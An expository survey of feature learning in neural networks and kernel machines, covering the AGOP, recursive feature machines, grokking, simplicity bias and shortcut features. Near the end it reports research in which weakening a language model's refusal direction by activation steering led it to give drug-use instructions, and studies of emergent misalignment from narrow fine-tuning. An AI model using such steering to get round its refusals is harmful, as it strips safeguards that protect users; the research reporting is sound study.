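To keep the update simple, we use only the diagonal of the AGOP. We take its square root and scale it so that x₁ and x₂ have weight 1, which gives the unused inputs weight 0.3. In the next fit, we multiply each entry A_jk by the weights of inputs j and k, so A₁₂ stays at 1 while an entry for two unused inputs shrinks elevenfold. The new AGOP entries for the unused inputs are about 0.1 per cent of those for x₁ and x₂, down from 9 per cent after the first fit.

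This feedback works only if the first fit depends more on the relevant inputs than on the others. With the target x₁x₂x₃, every entry of A would be noise, because a quadratic kernel contains no products of three inputs. The first AGOP would then not distinguish the three relevant inputs from the rest.

### Tables and images

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* compares versions of the algorithm on 120 tabular classification data sets from a standard collection. The Laplace kernel averaged 83.71 per cent accuracy without feature learning, 85.10 per cent with the AGOP, and 85.22 per cent when FACT, the formula for WᵀW at convergence, replaced the AGOP. Feature learning thus removed about a twelfth of the errors, and the choice between the two matrices made little difference.

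Good accuracy on tabular data is weak evidence that the RFM learns what neural networks learn. In a 2022 comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues on 121 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.37 per cent accuracy and neural networks 79.37 per cent. The plain Laplace kernel reached 83.76 per cent, so most of the RFM's advantage over networks came from the kernel.

On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the top eigenvector of the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of WᵀW, where W is the first-layer weight matrix of a trained network. This comparison covers only the leading direction.

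The two methods also learned the same planted feature, and both showed grokking, a late jump in test accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 500 photographs of airplanes and 53 of trucks, and added a small star to each, black or white depending on the class. The network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly, but its test accuracy was only about 80 per cent. With further training it rose to 99.38 per cent, as the star's pixels came to dominate the feature matrix. The RFM fitted the training images perfectly from the first iteration, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8 to 100 per cent as it learned the same pixels.

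### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the label depends on the sign of the product of a few inputs, and no smaller group of inputs gives any information about it. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* reports tests with 50 inputs, of which two, three or four were relevant. These tests used 500, 5,000 and 50,000 training examples respectively. After five iterations with a Gaussian kernel, the learned matrices were concentrated on the relevant inputs. The AGOP and FACT versions produced very similar matrices.

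With four relevant inputs and only 25,000 examples, the FACT version improved abruptly after a delay, much as a network does on this task. It became unstable if it kept running after finding the solution, so it needed early stopping.

### Modular arithmetic

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed comparison with networks. Its models learned to add, subtract, multiply or divide modulo 61 from a random subset of all pairs of numbers. Each number is encoded as a list of 61 entries with a single 1 marking its value, so each pair has 122 entries. This encoding contains no information about which numbers are close together.

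The RFM fitted its training data exactly at every iteration, so its training loss was always zero. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss barely changed. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100 per cent.

The learned matrix M had been changing all along. For addition and subtraction it ended in the form

M = [ A Cᵀ ; C A ]

Each of the four blocks is 61×61. Block A has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. Block C, which links the first number to the second, is circulant, meaning that its entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges of the block. Each entry depends only on the difference between the two numbers modulo 61, or on their sum modulo 61 if the diagonals run the other way.

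For multiplication and division, the same stripes appeared only after Mallinar and colleagues sorted the rows and columns by each number's exponent as a power of 2 modulo 61. Every number from 1 to 60 is such a power, and multiplying two powers of 2 adds their exponents.

A measure of how far C was from being circulant improved almost steadily during the first ten iterations, while the test loss improved little or not at all. But someone watching the training run could not have used this measure as a warning without already knowing what the solution looks like.

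To test whether the pattern causes the jump in accuracy, they filled C with a random circulant matrix and used the result to transform the inputs. An ordinary kernel method without feature learning then solved the task and did better than the RFM. Networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data when given the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 passes with untransformed inputs.

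Networks with one hidden layer learned circulant patterns without this help. The correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across the four operations. A network that did not generalise fully without regularisation grokked when trained with either weight decay or a penalty on the trace of the AGOP.

Different runs can still learn different matrices. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, the AGOP and FACT versions of the RFM learned different circulant patterns from the same training pairs, and both reached perfect test accuracy. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for a shared type of feature than for a shared set of directions.

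These features are not low-rank, although a low-rank solution exists. It places each number on a circle at an angle proportional to its value, then adds the angles. Each number takes two coordinates, so four input directions are enough for the whole task. Neither the RFM nor the networks found this solution. Learning from the AGOP can concentrate a model on a few directions, as in sparse parity, but it doesn't always do so.

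Mallinar and colleagues also prove that a quadratic kernel with suitable circulant features computes subtraction with the Fourier-based method that earlier research had found in trained networks. The proof uses all possible pairs and a separate, preset matrix for each answer. It shows why circulant features work, but not how the RFM finds them from part of the data.

### Collapse of the classes

Late in training, classifiers often show neural collapse, in which the embeddings of all training examples in a class move to nearly the same point and the points for different classes spread out evenly. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) reproduced this with Deep RFM, a multilayer version of RFM. Each layer fits a kernel regression to its inputs, multiplies the inputs by the square root of the AGOP, and passes them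 through random, untrained weights and a nonlinear function.

After 18 layers, examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 were close to full collapse. The AGOP step caused all the contraction within classes, and the random weights partly undid it.

A linear model shows why. Suppose f(x) = βᵀx fits every label exactly, where the label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The AGOP is ββᵀ. After multiplication by its square root, the inner product of two examples is

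xᵀββᵀx′ = yᵀy′

This is 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 if they don't, so each class collapses to a single point in one step. For kernels that are nearly linear, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the data approach this arrangement exponentially from layer to layer, up to a small error. The linear argument uses only the exact fit to the training labels, so it would also hold for random labels. Collapse is therefore not evidence that the learned features are useful for new data.

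They also looked for the same mechanism in ordinary networks trained by SGD from small starting weights. In a weight matrix W = Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the v's and σ's, which determine WᵀW, caused most of the contraction within classes, and the nonlinear functions contributed much less. But the average correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was only about 0.74 in the MLPs and ResNets, so the AGOP accounts for this contraction only approximately. The classes became much more evenly spread only in the last layer.

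### When a single fit finds the directions

The RFM depends on its first AGOP, which comes from a model that may still predict badly. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that this AGOP can identify the directions of a multi-index function long before the model predicts the function accurately.

Suppose the target is a polynomial in r directions of a d-dimensional input. One can split it into components of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, each uncorrelated with the others. With

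n = d^(p+δ), 0 < δ < 1

examples, kernel regression learns the components up to degree p and almost nothing of the rest. Its AGOP is then close to that of the learned part alone. If the learned part varies along all r directions, the top r eigenvectors of the AGOP recover them, with an error that vanishes as d grows.

One of the paper's test functions depends on a single direction z and has components of degrees 1 and 4. With 100 input variables, the direction should become detectable at around 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples. Predicting the whole function with ordinary kernel regression takes on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples.

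The AGOP misses any direction that appears only in components of degree above p. If the target were z₁ + z₂³ − 3z₂, where the z₂ part is purely of degree 3, the AGOP from 1,000 examples would show z₁ but not z₂. Finding z₂ with the AGOP would take more than d³ (a million) examples.

The theorem assumes that each input coordinate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the number of directions and the degree are fixed. The kernel must be a sufficiently smooth function of the inner product of two inputs. This covers polynomial and Gaussian kernels on these inputs, but not the Laplace kernel. The relevant directions must also be spread over many coordinates, because the square of a single coordinate is always 1 and a target that is a function of that square would be constant, whereas the square of a sum of many coordinates varies.

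The last assumption excludes sparse parity, in which the relevant directions are individual coordinates. The RFM still solved the four-input task with 50,000 examples, whereas d⁴ is 6.25 million. Recovery is therefore possible outside the theorem's conditions and with much less data than the theorem requires, at least when the algorithm can iterate.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the first update of M enlarges every relevant direction by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η) relative to the irrelevant ones. Here κ is the smallest mean squared slope of the learned part along a relevant direction, and η is a small constant that keeps unused directions from vanishing. For κ = 1, δ = 1/2 and 100 inputs, the theorem's choice of η makes this factor roughly two. They conjecture, but do not prove, what the second fit learns. In simulations with 100 inputs, five iterations substantially improved the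 directions and the predictions.

### What remains for gradient descent to explain

The RFM shows that gradient descent on weights isn't necessary for finding relevant inputs, grokking or neural collapse. Mallinar and colleagues point out that grokking can't always be caused by the size of a network's weights, its optimiser or a late switch from lazy to rich training, since the RFM has none of these and its features improve from the start.

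This doesn't show that networks learn by the same procedure. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* suggests that both methods may approach the same solution in different ways. If the matrix W in a kernel method were learned by gradient descent with weight decay, it would satisfy the FACT formula at convergence. The FACT version of the RFM searches for such a solution directly, and the AGOP version approximates it when the FACT and AGOP matrices are similar. The RFM may therefore roughly minimise the same penalised loss.

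The two methods should differ in the earlier example with rare inputs, where an RFM based on the AGOP would favour the common inputs, while the network's weights favour the rare ones.

The basic RFM also learns only one linear reweighting of the original inputs, comparable to a network's first layer. Deep RFM has more layers but fits them one after another, so, unlike in gradient descent, later layers can't influence what earlier ones learn.

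### Concept directions in language models

The RFM can also find directions inside a network that gradient descent has already trained. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on prompts labelled by whether they contained a concept, such as harmfulness or Shakespearean English. At each layer, they fitted an RFM to predict the label from the model's activations and took the top eigenvector of its AGOP as the concept's direction. As few as 64 labelled prompts were enough to find a direction.

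Simpler methods often detected concepts nearly as well. The table gives accuracy on hallucination tests, using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with eight billion weights.

| Test | RFM (%) | Linear regression (%) | Logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 |
| FAVA | 63.9 | 62.6 | 57.8 |
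| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |

The RFM's clearest advantage was on the general HaluEval test, which reused directions learned from questions and answers. On the last two tests, its lead over linear regression was smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

Good detection shows only that the activations contain information about a concept, while steering tests whether the model uses the concept's direction. Beaglehole and colleagues added a multiple of each layer's concept vector to that layer's activations as the model generated text, and its answers shifted towards the concept. They also combined concepts, for example to get dishonest answers in verse.

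The latest version of this work appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the paper covers 512 concepts, and finding a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Weakening the direction for refusal made a model give instructions for using cocaine.

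These experiments show that AGOP directions can control a trained model, but not that the model formed its concepts through the AGOP. The researchers supply the labels, and other methods can also produce steering directions. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses five such methods, including the RFM and the difference between average activations for prompts with and without the concept.

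## Which features a network learns and which it neglects

The AGOP shows which directions a network ignores, but not whether they contain only noise or information that another model could have used.

Morwani and colleagues make this distinction with a second model in their formal definition of low-dimensional simplicity bias (LD-SB). Let P be the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input, and P⊥ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. A model f has LD-SB if, for some P,

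- k is much smaller than d;
- f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for any two examples x and x′;
- a new model trained only on P⊥x predicts the labels accurately.

The mixed input Px + P⊥x′ takes its components along a few directions from one example, x, and the rest from another, x′. Unlike the AGOP, this test changes the input by realistic amounts, so a tiny, rapid oscillation like the earlier sine term hardly affects the result.

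### One easy coordinate among many

Morwani and colleagues prove that a wide network can neglect any number of useful features if one simpler feature is available. In their data model, the label y is 1 or −1, and the coordinates are independent given y. The first coordinate, x₁, is at least γ in positive examples and at most −γ in negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. No threshold on any other coordinate does this, because each of the others can be −1 or 1 in positive examples and 0 in negative ones. But at least one of them never has the same value in both classes, so a model could classify every example without x₁. For instance, if x₂ is always 0 in negative examples and always 1 or −1 in positive ones, the model only needs to compute |x₂|.

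The theorem is about a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient flow in the rich regime with the usual classification loss. If γ is at least 1 and training converges, then, apart from its overall scale, the network computes a function that needs only two units:

f(x) = [φ(1 + γx₁) − φ(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²))

Here φ is the ReLU. The other coordinates have no effect, even if there are a million of them and each would be enough on its own.

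The weights, the AGOP and the projection P all have rank one here. The input weights of the two units are multiples of (γ, 0, …, 0) and (−γ, 0, …, 0). On every example one unit is active and the other outputs zero, so the gradient is always γ/(4√(1 + γ²)) along x₁ and zero in every other coordinate. The AGOP has a single nonzero entry, γ²/(16(1 + γ²)), in the top-left corner, and WᵀW and P also have their only nonzero entry there. The neural feature ansatz holds exactly, but rank one is an easy case.

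### Why the easy coordinate wins

The proof starts from a theorem by Chizat and Bach (2020). They showed that if training converges in this setting, it converges to the network with the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest value of yf(x) in the data. Doubling all the weights would trivially increase the margin, so the comparison is limited to networks in which every unit satisfies ‖w‖² + b² + a² = 1, where w is the unit's input weights, b its bias and a its output weight. The network averages the outputs of its units.

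The margin is the smallest value of yf(x), so any weighted average of yf(x) over the examples is an upper bound on it. Morwani and colleagues put half the weight on one negative example, (−γ, 0, …, 0), and spread the other half evenly over the 2^(d−1) positive examples (γ, ±1, …, ±1). (The paper's formula swaps the weights of the two classes.) Since the network averages its units, its weighted average of yf(x) can't exceed that of its best single unit, so the problem reduces to finding that unit.

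Take a unit with a positive output weight. On the positive examples its input is

γw₁ + b ± w₂ ± … ± w_d

Increasing w₂ raises the input on half of the positive examples and lowers it on the other half. That helps only if the ReLU cuts off part of the decrease, and it leaves less of the fixed total squared weight for w₁ and b, which raise the input on all the positive examples. With γ = 1 and two coordinates, the best choice is w₁ = b = ½, which gives an average response of 1. Putting the same squared weight entirely on w₂ gives an average response of 0.35. Morwani and colleagues prove that zero is the best value for w₂ to w_d in any dimension. A unit with a negative output weight should respond to the negative example, where all the other coordinates are zero, so weights on those coordinates don't help there either.

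The two units in the formula for f are the best ones, and together they reach the upper bound. For γ = 1 the margin is √2/4, or about 0.35. A network that used only x₂, which takes the values 0 and ±1, could reach a margin of at most 0.1. Computing |x₂| takes two units and a threshold, so the same amount of weight produces a smaller output.

A large margin in this sense doesn't make the network robust. Suppose γ = 1 and there are 100 other coordinates. The negative example is then √104, or about 10.2, away from every positive example used in the proof. If a classifier chose the nearest of these examples, its output would stay the same under any change to the input shorter than about 5.1, but the trained network's output changes when x₁ alone moves by slightly more than 1.

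### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, and it assumes convergence instead of proving it. Morwani and colleagues explain that researchers don't yet know precisely which solution gradient flow approaches in deeper networks.

It also requires that exactly one coordinate separate the classes linearly. If two coordinates did, weight on either would raise the response on all the positive examples, and the same calculation would favour a unit that used both. The weights would still have rank one, but their single direction would combine the two features, so low rank alone is not evidence that a network has neglected a feature.

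*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for networks of finite width. Gradient flow from small starting weights converges to a linear classifier, which depends on a single input direction. The proof assumes that the units have no biases and use leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero. The data must also be linearly separable, and for every example x, the opposite point −x must occur with the opposite label. In this case the linear classifier also has the largest margin. But adding three suitable points to a linearly separable data set can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest. Margin maximisation therefore does not fully explain the preference for a simple function, which can persist when a more complicated function would have a larger margin.

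In the lazy regime, Morwani and colleagues prove a weaker result for the examples used in the proof above. If γ is at least 7 but small compared with √d, and d is large enough, the predicted label depends only on x₁, even though the first-layer matrix keeps a high rank. The other coordinates may still affect the size of the output.

### Tests on image features

Morwani and colleagues looked for LD-SB in more realistic data. They passed images through a frozen ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and used its 2,048 outputs as the inputs to a new network with 100 hidden ReLU units. The images came from four datasets. Imagenette has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and its binary version has two, a fish (the tench) and a dog breed. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph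 of a vehicle, and either half is enough to determine the label.

In the rich regime, the subspace was the span of the leading singular directions of the trained first layer. In the lazy regime, the weights don't reveal a small subspace, so it was found by searching for a projection from which the network still predicted correctly, while the remaining directions gave uninformative predictions.

| Data | Regime | Directions kept | Full model (%) | Other directions swapped (%) | New model on the other directions (%) |
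|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | Rich | 1 | 93.05 | 89.94 | 91.35 |
| Binary Imagenette | Lazy | 1 | 92.75 | 90.07 | 91.77 |
| Imagenette | Rich | 10 | 79.52 | 75.89 | 71.93 |
| Imagenette | Lazy | 15 | 79.97 | 68.25 | 77.34 |
| Waterbirds | Rich | 3 | 91.88 | 91.47 | 89.92 |
| Waterbirds | Lazy | 6 | 90.46 | 89.67 | 89.50 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Rich | 1 | 99.69 | 94.15 | 98.95 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Lazy | 2 | 99.74 | 99.45 | 98.54 |

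On binary Imagenette in the rich regime, the network needed only one of 2,048 directions for nearly all of its accuracy. When inputs combined that direction from one example with the other 2,047 from another, the network's predictions matched the second example's label 49.53 per cent of the time, which is chance. Yet a new model trained without the preferred direction reached 91.35 per cent accuracy.

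The evidence is weaker for the ten-class version. In the rich regime, the new model's accuracy was almost eight percentage points lower, so the neglected directions were informative but not equivalent to the learned ones. In the lazy regime, swapping the neglected directions lowered the original network's accuracy by nearly 12 points, so that network used them to some extent.

The swap also changed the network's raw outputs more than it changed the predicted labels. In the rich regime, the outputs moved by 25 to 39 per cent of their size. The condition f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) therefore holds quite well for the predicted labels but only roughly for the outputs.

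Any linear classifier with two classes depends on one direction, and these networks were nearly linear, so their dependence on one direction is less surprising than it sounds. A linear classifier restricted to the two leading directions reproduced about 96 per cent of the network's decisions on binary Imagenette and 97 per cent on Waterbirds. The result is a bias because the new model succeeded on the remaining directions. The experiment doesn't show which parts of the image the network neglected, because the directions are combinations of ResNet-50's outputs.

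Morwani and colleagues also trained deeper networks on these features. The effective rank of the weights still fell during training, but less in the early layers.

### Digits, stars and eyes

The diagonal of the AGOP can show which pixels of an image a network neglects. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on pixels. One training set contained 50,000 images, each joining an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The diagonals of both WᵀW and the AGOP were concentrated on the digit, and the correlation between the two matrices was 0.85.

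The feature a network prefers can be very small. In another experiment, 1,000 photographs of planes and trucks had a star in the upper left corner, black for planes and gold for trucks. The network relied almost exclusively on the star, which fitted into a patch of 7×8 pixels, about 0.6 per cent of the image.

The lipstick network described earlier relied much more on the eyes than on the lips, even though nobody had planted a shortcut in its data. Perhaps people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this shortcut.

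Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that the ansatz explains this behaviour. Changing a simple, strongly predictive feature changes the output a lot, so the feature has a large entry in the AGOP, and training then amplifies it. This explains how an early preference grows, but not why the network preferred the feature to begin with. One possible reason, based on the margin calculation above, is that a ReLU network can compute some features with much smaller weights than others.

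### Features that are present but unused

Like the AGOP, the swap test misses features that are present in a hidden layer but don't affect the output. Training a new last layer on the frozen network can reveal them.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks that relied on shortcuts. In the standard version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it classified worst. A standard network reached 73.8 per cent on the ordinary test images and 93.7 per cent when the birds were on a plain grey background. Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds, scoring 94 per cent on grey. It scored only 38.4 per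 cent on the ordinary test images because the background influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

They then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives accuracies for four benchmarks, with each benchmark's shortcut in brackets.

| Benchmark | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
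|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Hair colour (gender) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences (negation words) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments (mentions of identity groups) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

All four networks had been pretrained on large general datasets, which could explain part of this success. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small ResNet from scratch on images with a digit 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network's accuracy was zero on images whose halves disagreed. A new last layer could still identify the bottom object accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* had tested only the network's own predictions, so it could not have detected this.

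Last-layer retraining needs new information about which feature to rely on. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why it sometimes helps even when the held-out data seem no better than the training data. They found that it worked mainly because the held-out data had a better balance of groups, sometimes as a side effect of balancing the classes. When the balance was the same as in the training data, retraining brought no improvement. They had first suspected neural collapse, but the embeddings hadn't collapsed after a normal amount of training.

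### Features learned late

A network may also learn a complex feature long after a simple one, with a delay that depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose the simple feature matches the label in a share λ of the examples, and the complex feature matches it in all of them. With the logistic loss, if the network gives an example's correct label probability p, the gradient with respect to the network's output has size 1 − p. At the start, p is 0.5 for every example, so the average size is also 0.5.

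Now suppose the network has fitted the simple feature as well as possible. It assigns probability λ to the label that the simple feature suggests. The examples where the features agree each push with strength 1 − λ, and those where they disagree with strength λ. For the simple feature, these pushes cancel. For the complex feature they all point the same way, and their average is

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

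At λ = 0.9 this is 0.18, a little over a third of the original push. At λ = 0.99 it is about 0.02, 25 times weaker than at the start, and half of it comes from the 1 per cent of examples where the features disagree. At λ = 1 the push goes to zero as the network grows more confident.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured such delays on parity tasks like those in the sparse parity experiments above. The simple feature depended on fewer inputs than the complex one. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples. Raising the correlation λ made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the network took much longer to learn the complex feature. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the complex feature perfectly. With a limited data set, slower learning led to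 worse final performance.

The hidden units separated into two groups, one for each feature. The units for the simple feature remained after the network learned the complex one, and their output weights stayed stable, especially when λ was high. Retraining the last layer improved the predictions mainly by reducing these weights. This explains why retraining only the last layer can be enough when the features occupy different units.

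A network doesn't always learn the simple feature first. Qiu and colleagues also tested functions that a network can learn in small steps, from easy parts to hard ones, and the network learned parts of both the simple and complex features at the same time. Some methods stop training early to find out which examples a shortcut explains, but by then the network may already have learned some of the complex feature.

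### Features lost or never learned

In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, each image was labelled car or truck and had a digit in its top half. The vehicle, which was the complex feature, could not be recovered well when the digit predicted the label perfectly. If the correlation was instead 99 or 95 per cent, a new last layer classified the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone.

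In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network to label photographs as car, truck, cat or dog, pairing each with a digit that narrowed the label to two options. One digit appeared only with cars and cats, for example, so the network had to tell vehicles from animals but not cats from dogs. When Du paired that digit with dogs, the network called 99 per cent of them cats. The network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on the four labels was only 49.24 per cent when photographs and digits were combined freely. A new last layer raised this to 68.12 per cent, compared with 87.75 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone. The original network had therefore learned to tell vehicles from animals, but had only partly learned the distinctions within each group, which the digit made unnecessary.

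The lost information may survive in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, trained a new classifier on selected features from all layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that retraining the last layer helped on medical images of skin but did not remove all the shortcuts.

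In Morwani and colleagues' rich regime, every hidden unit of the limiting network responds only to x₁, so no new last layer could recover the other coordinates. In their lazy regime, the hidden units keep their random weights and respond to every coordinate, so the neglected features remain available. A high-rank first layer is therefore useful even when the network's output depends on one direction, because someone can later retrain the layers above it.

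### When neglect helps

Discarding directions is useful when they contain mostly noise. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces and used WᵀW to select the most important 2 per cent of the pixel values, 553 out of 27,648. New networks trained on only these values were consistently more accurate than networks trained on the whole images.

Relying on a shortcut also improves accuracy on data where the shortcut still predicts the label. In the grokking experiment described earlier, relying on the star improved test accuracy because the test images had stars too, but that feature would be useless on photographs without stars. The benchmark table shows the same trade-off. Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points on data with the training set's mix of groups, and raised accuracy for the worst group by 9 to 41 points.

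Whether neglecting a feature does harm depends on the data the network is later used on, so it can't be determined from the training loss. The harm is greatest when the neglected feature determines the label and the one the network relies on is only correlated with it.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour in language models

Two different solutions can also fit a language model's training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or to give harmful answers in general. Models often learn the general version, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

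A weight change of rank one is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues showed this with a rank-1 LoRA adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the result in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They added one such adapter to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 14 billion weights, and trained it on risky financial advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The share of harmful but coherent answers rose sharply. They found no strong effect on a standard test with harmful requests.

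A rank-1 adapter measures a layer's input along one direction and adds a proportional multiple of one fixed direction to the layer's output. For the adapter to cause misbehavior only on financial questions, its input direction would have to distinguish finance from other topics. When every training example is about finance, making that distinction does not reduce the training loss.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2026) compares the narrow and general solutions directly. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution is much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to get around this by varying the learning rate during training. On one model and one set of risky financial advice, none of the 29 schedules counted in their conference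 abstract gave better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't show that a narrow solution can't be reached, because all the runs may have ended in the same kind of solution.

Different kinds of harmful data also change the weights in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes from separate narrow tasks point in similar directions and share low-dimensional subspaces. Interpolating between models trained on two such tasks produced models that were still harmful.

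This resembles simplicity bias, if a rule that doesn't depend on the topic counts as simpler. It isn't LD-SB, which concerns how a model's output depends on its input and requires the neglected part of the input to predict the label too. Like other LoRA results, the adapter experiments show only that a low-rank change is sufficient.

The effect also depends on details of the data. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, where the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and further bad advice no longer affected it. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that harmful behaviour spreads more readily to prompts whose structure resembles that of the training prompts. Zhang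 and colleagues saw some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

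## Changing which features are learned

If a network neglects useful features because it learns along only a few directions, then removing those directions, or changing how fast the network learns along them, should help it learn the neglected features. Researchers have tried both methods, which also tests the explanation.

### Removing directions from the input

Morwani and colleagues propose OrthoP (orthogonal projection). It trains a first model in the rich regime, finds the leading singular directions of that model's first-layer weights, and removes each input's components along those directions. It then trains a second model on what remains of the inputs. To make predictions, OrthoP averages the two models' raw outputs.

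This method works perfectly in the data model of the theorem on low-dimensional simplicity bias. The first network uses only x₁, so the projection sets x₁ to zero in every example, and the second network has to use the other coordinates. The coordinates are independent given the label, so the two networks' outputs are also independent given the label.

For real data, they measured how often the models make different mistakes:

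mistake diversity = 1 − (examples both models get wrong) / (mistakes of the more accurate model)

They also measured the correlation between the models' outputs within each class. The table compares OrthoP with two ordinary training runs, again using small networks on frozen ResNet-50 features.

| Data | Mistake diversity, ordinary (%) | Mistake diversity, OrthoP (%) | Output correlation, ordinary (%) | Output correlation, OrthoP (%) |
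|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 3.87 | 21.15 | 99.88 | 90.86 |
| Imagenette | 6.60 | 11.44 | 99.31 | 91.00 |
| Waterbirds | 2.90 | 14.53 | 99.66 | 93.81 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.00 | 5.56 | 99.76 | 78.74 |

The second model is clearly different from the first, but not by much. On binary Imagenette, the two models share 79 per cent of the more accurate one's mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, they would share only about 9 per cent, because the less accurate model is wrong on about 9 per cent of the images. The theory also predicts a correlation of zero within each class, but the measured value is 91 per cent. In real image features, an example that is hard to classify from the first model's directions is usually hard to classify from the other directions too.

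The OrthoP pair was much more robust to random noise than a pair of ordinary models. This noise is independent along perpendicular directions, so it rarely causes both OrthoP models to make errors at once, whereas two ordinary models rely on nearly the same direction and fail together. The test suits the method because Morwani and colleagues added the noise to the ResNet-50 features, not to the images. It doesn't show that the pair would be robust to a misleading background.

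### Removing directions from every layer

The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* extends the idea to all the layers. After training a network, it takes the top three input directions of each weight matrix, adds them to a growing collection V, and restarts from new random weights. In the next round, it projects every gradient:

∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

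It projects the weights in the same way, so no layer can reuse a direction from an earlier round.

The test used MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image pairs a digit with a vehicle. It checked which half a four-layer MLP used by replacing either the digit or the vehicle with one from the other class and keeping the label. In the first round, swapping the digit caused errors on nearly all the images, and swapping the vehicle changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 70 per cent of the images, and swapping the digit caused errors on fewer than half. The later networks therefore relied mainly on the vehicle, which ordinary training neglects.

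They did so only after the projection had removed most of the digit's signal. In the first round, the top singular directions of the first layer were digit detectors. Over the next rounds they picked out finer and finer strokes, and then the vehicle appeared. Error on new images also rose from round to round, because the vehicle is harder to recognise.

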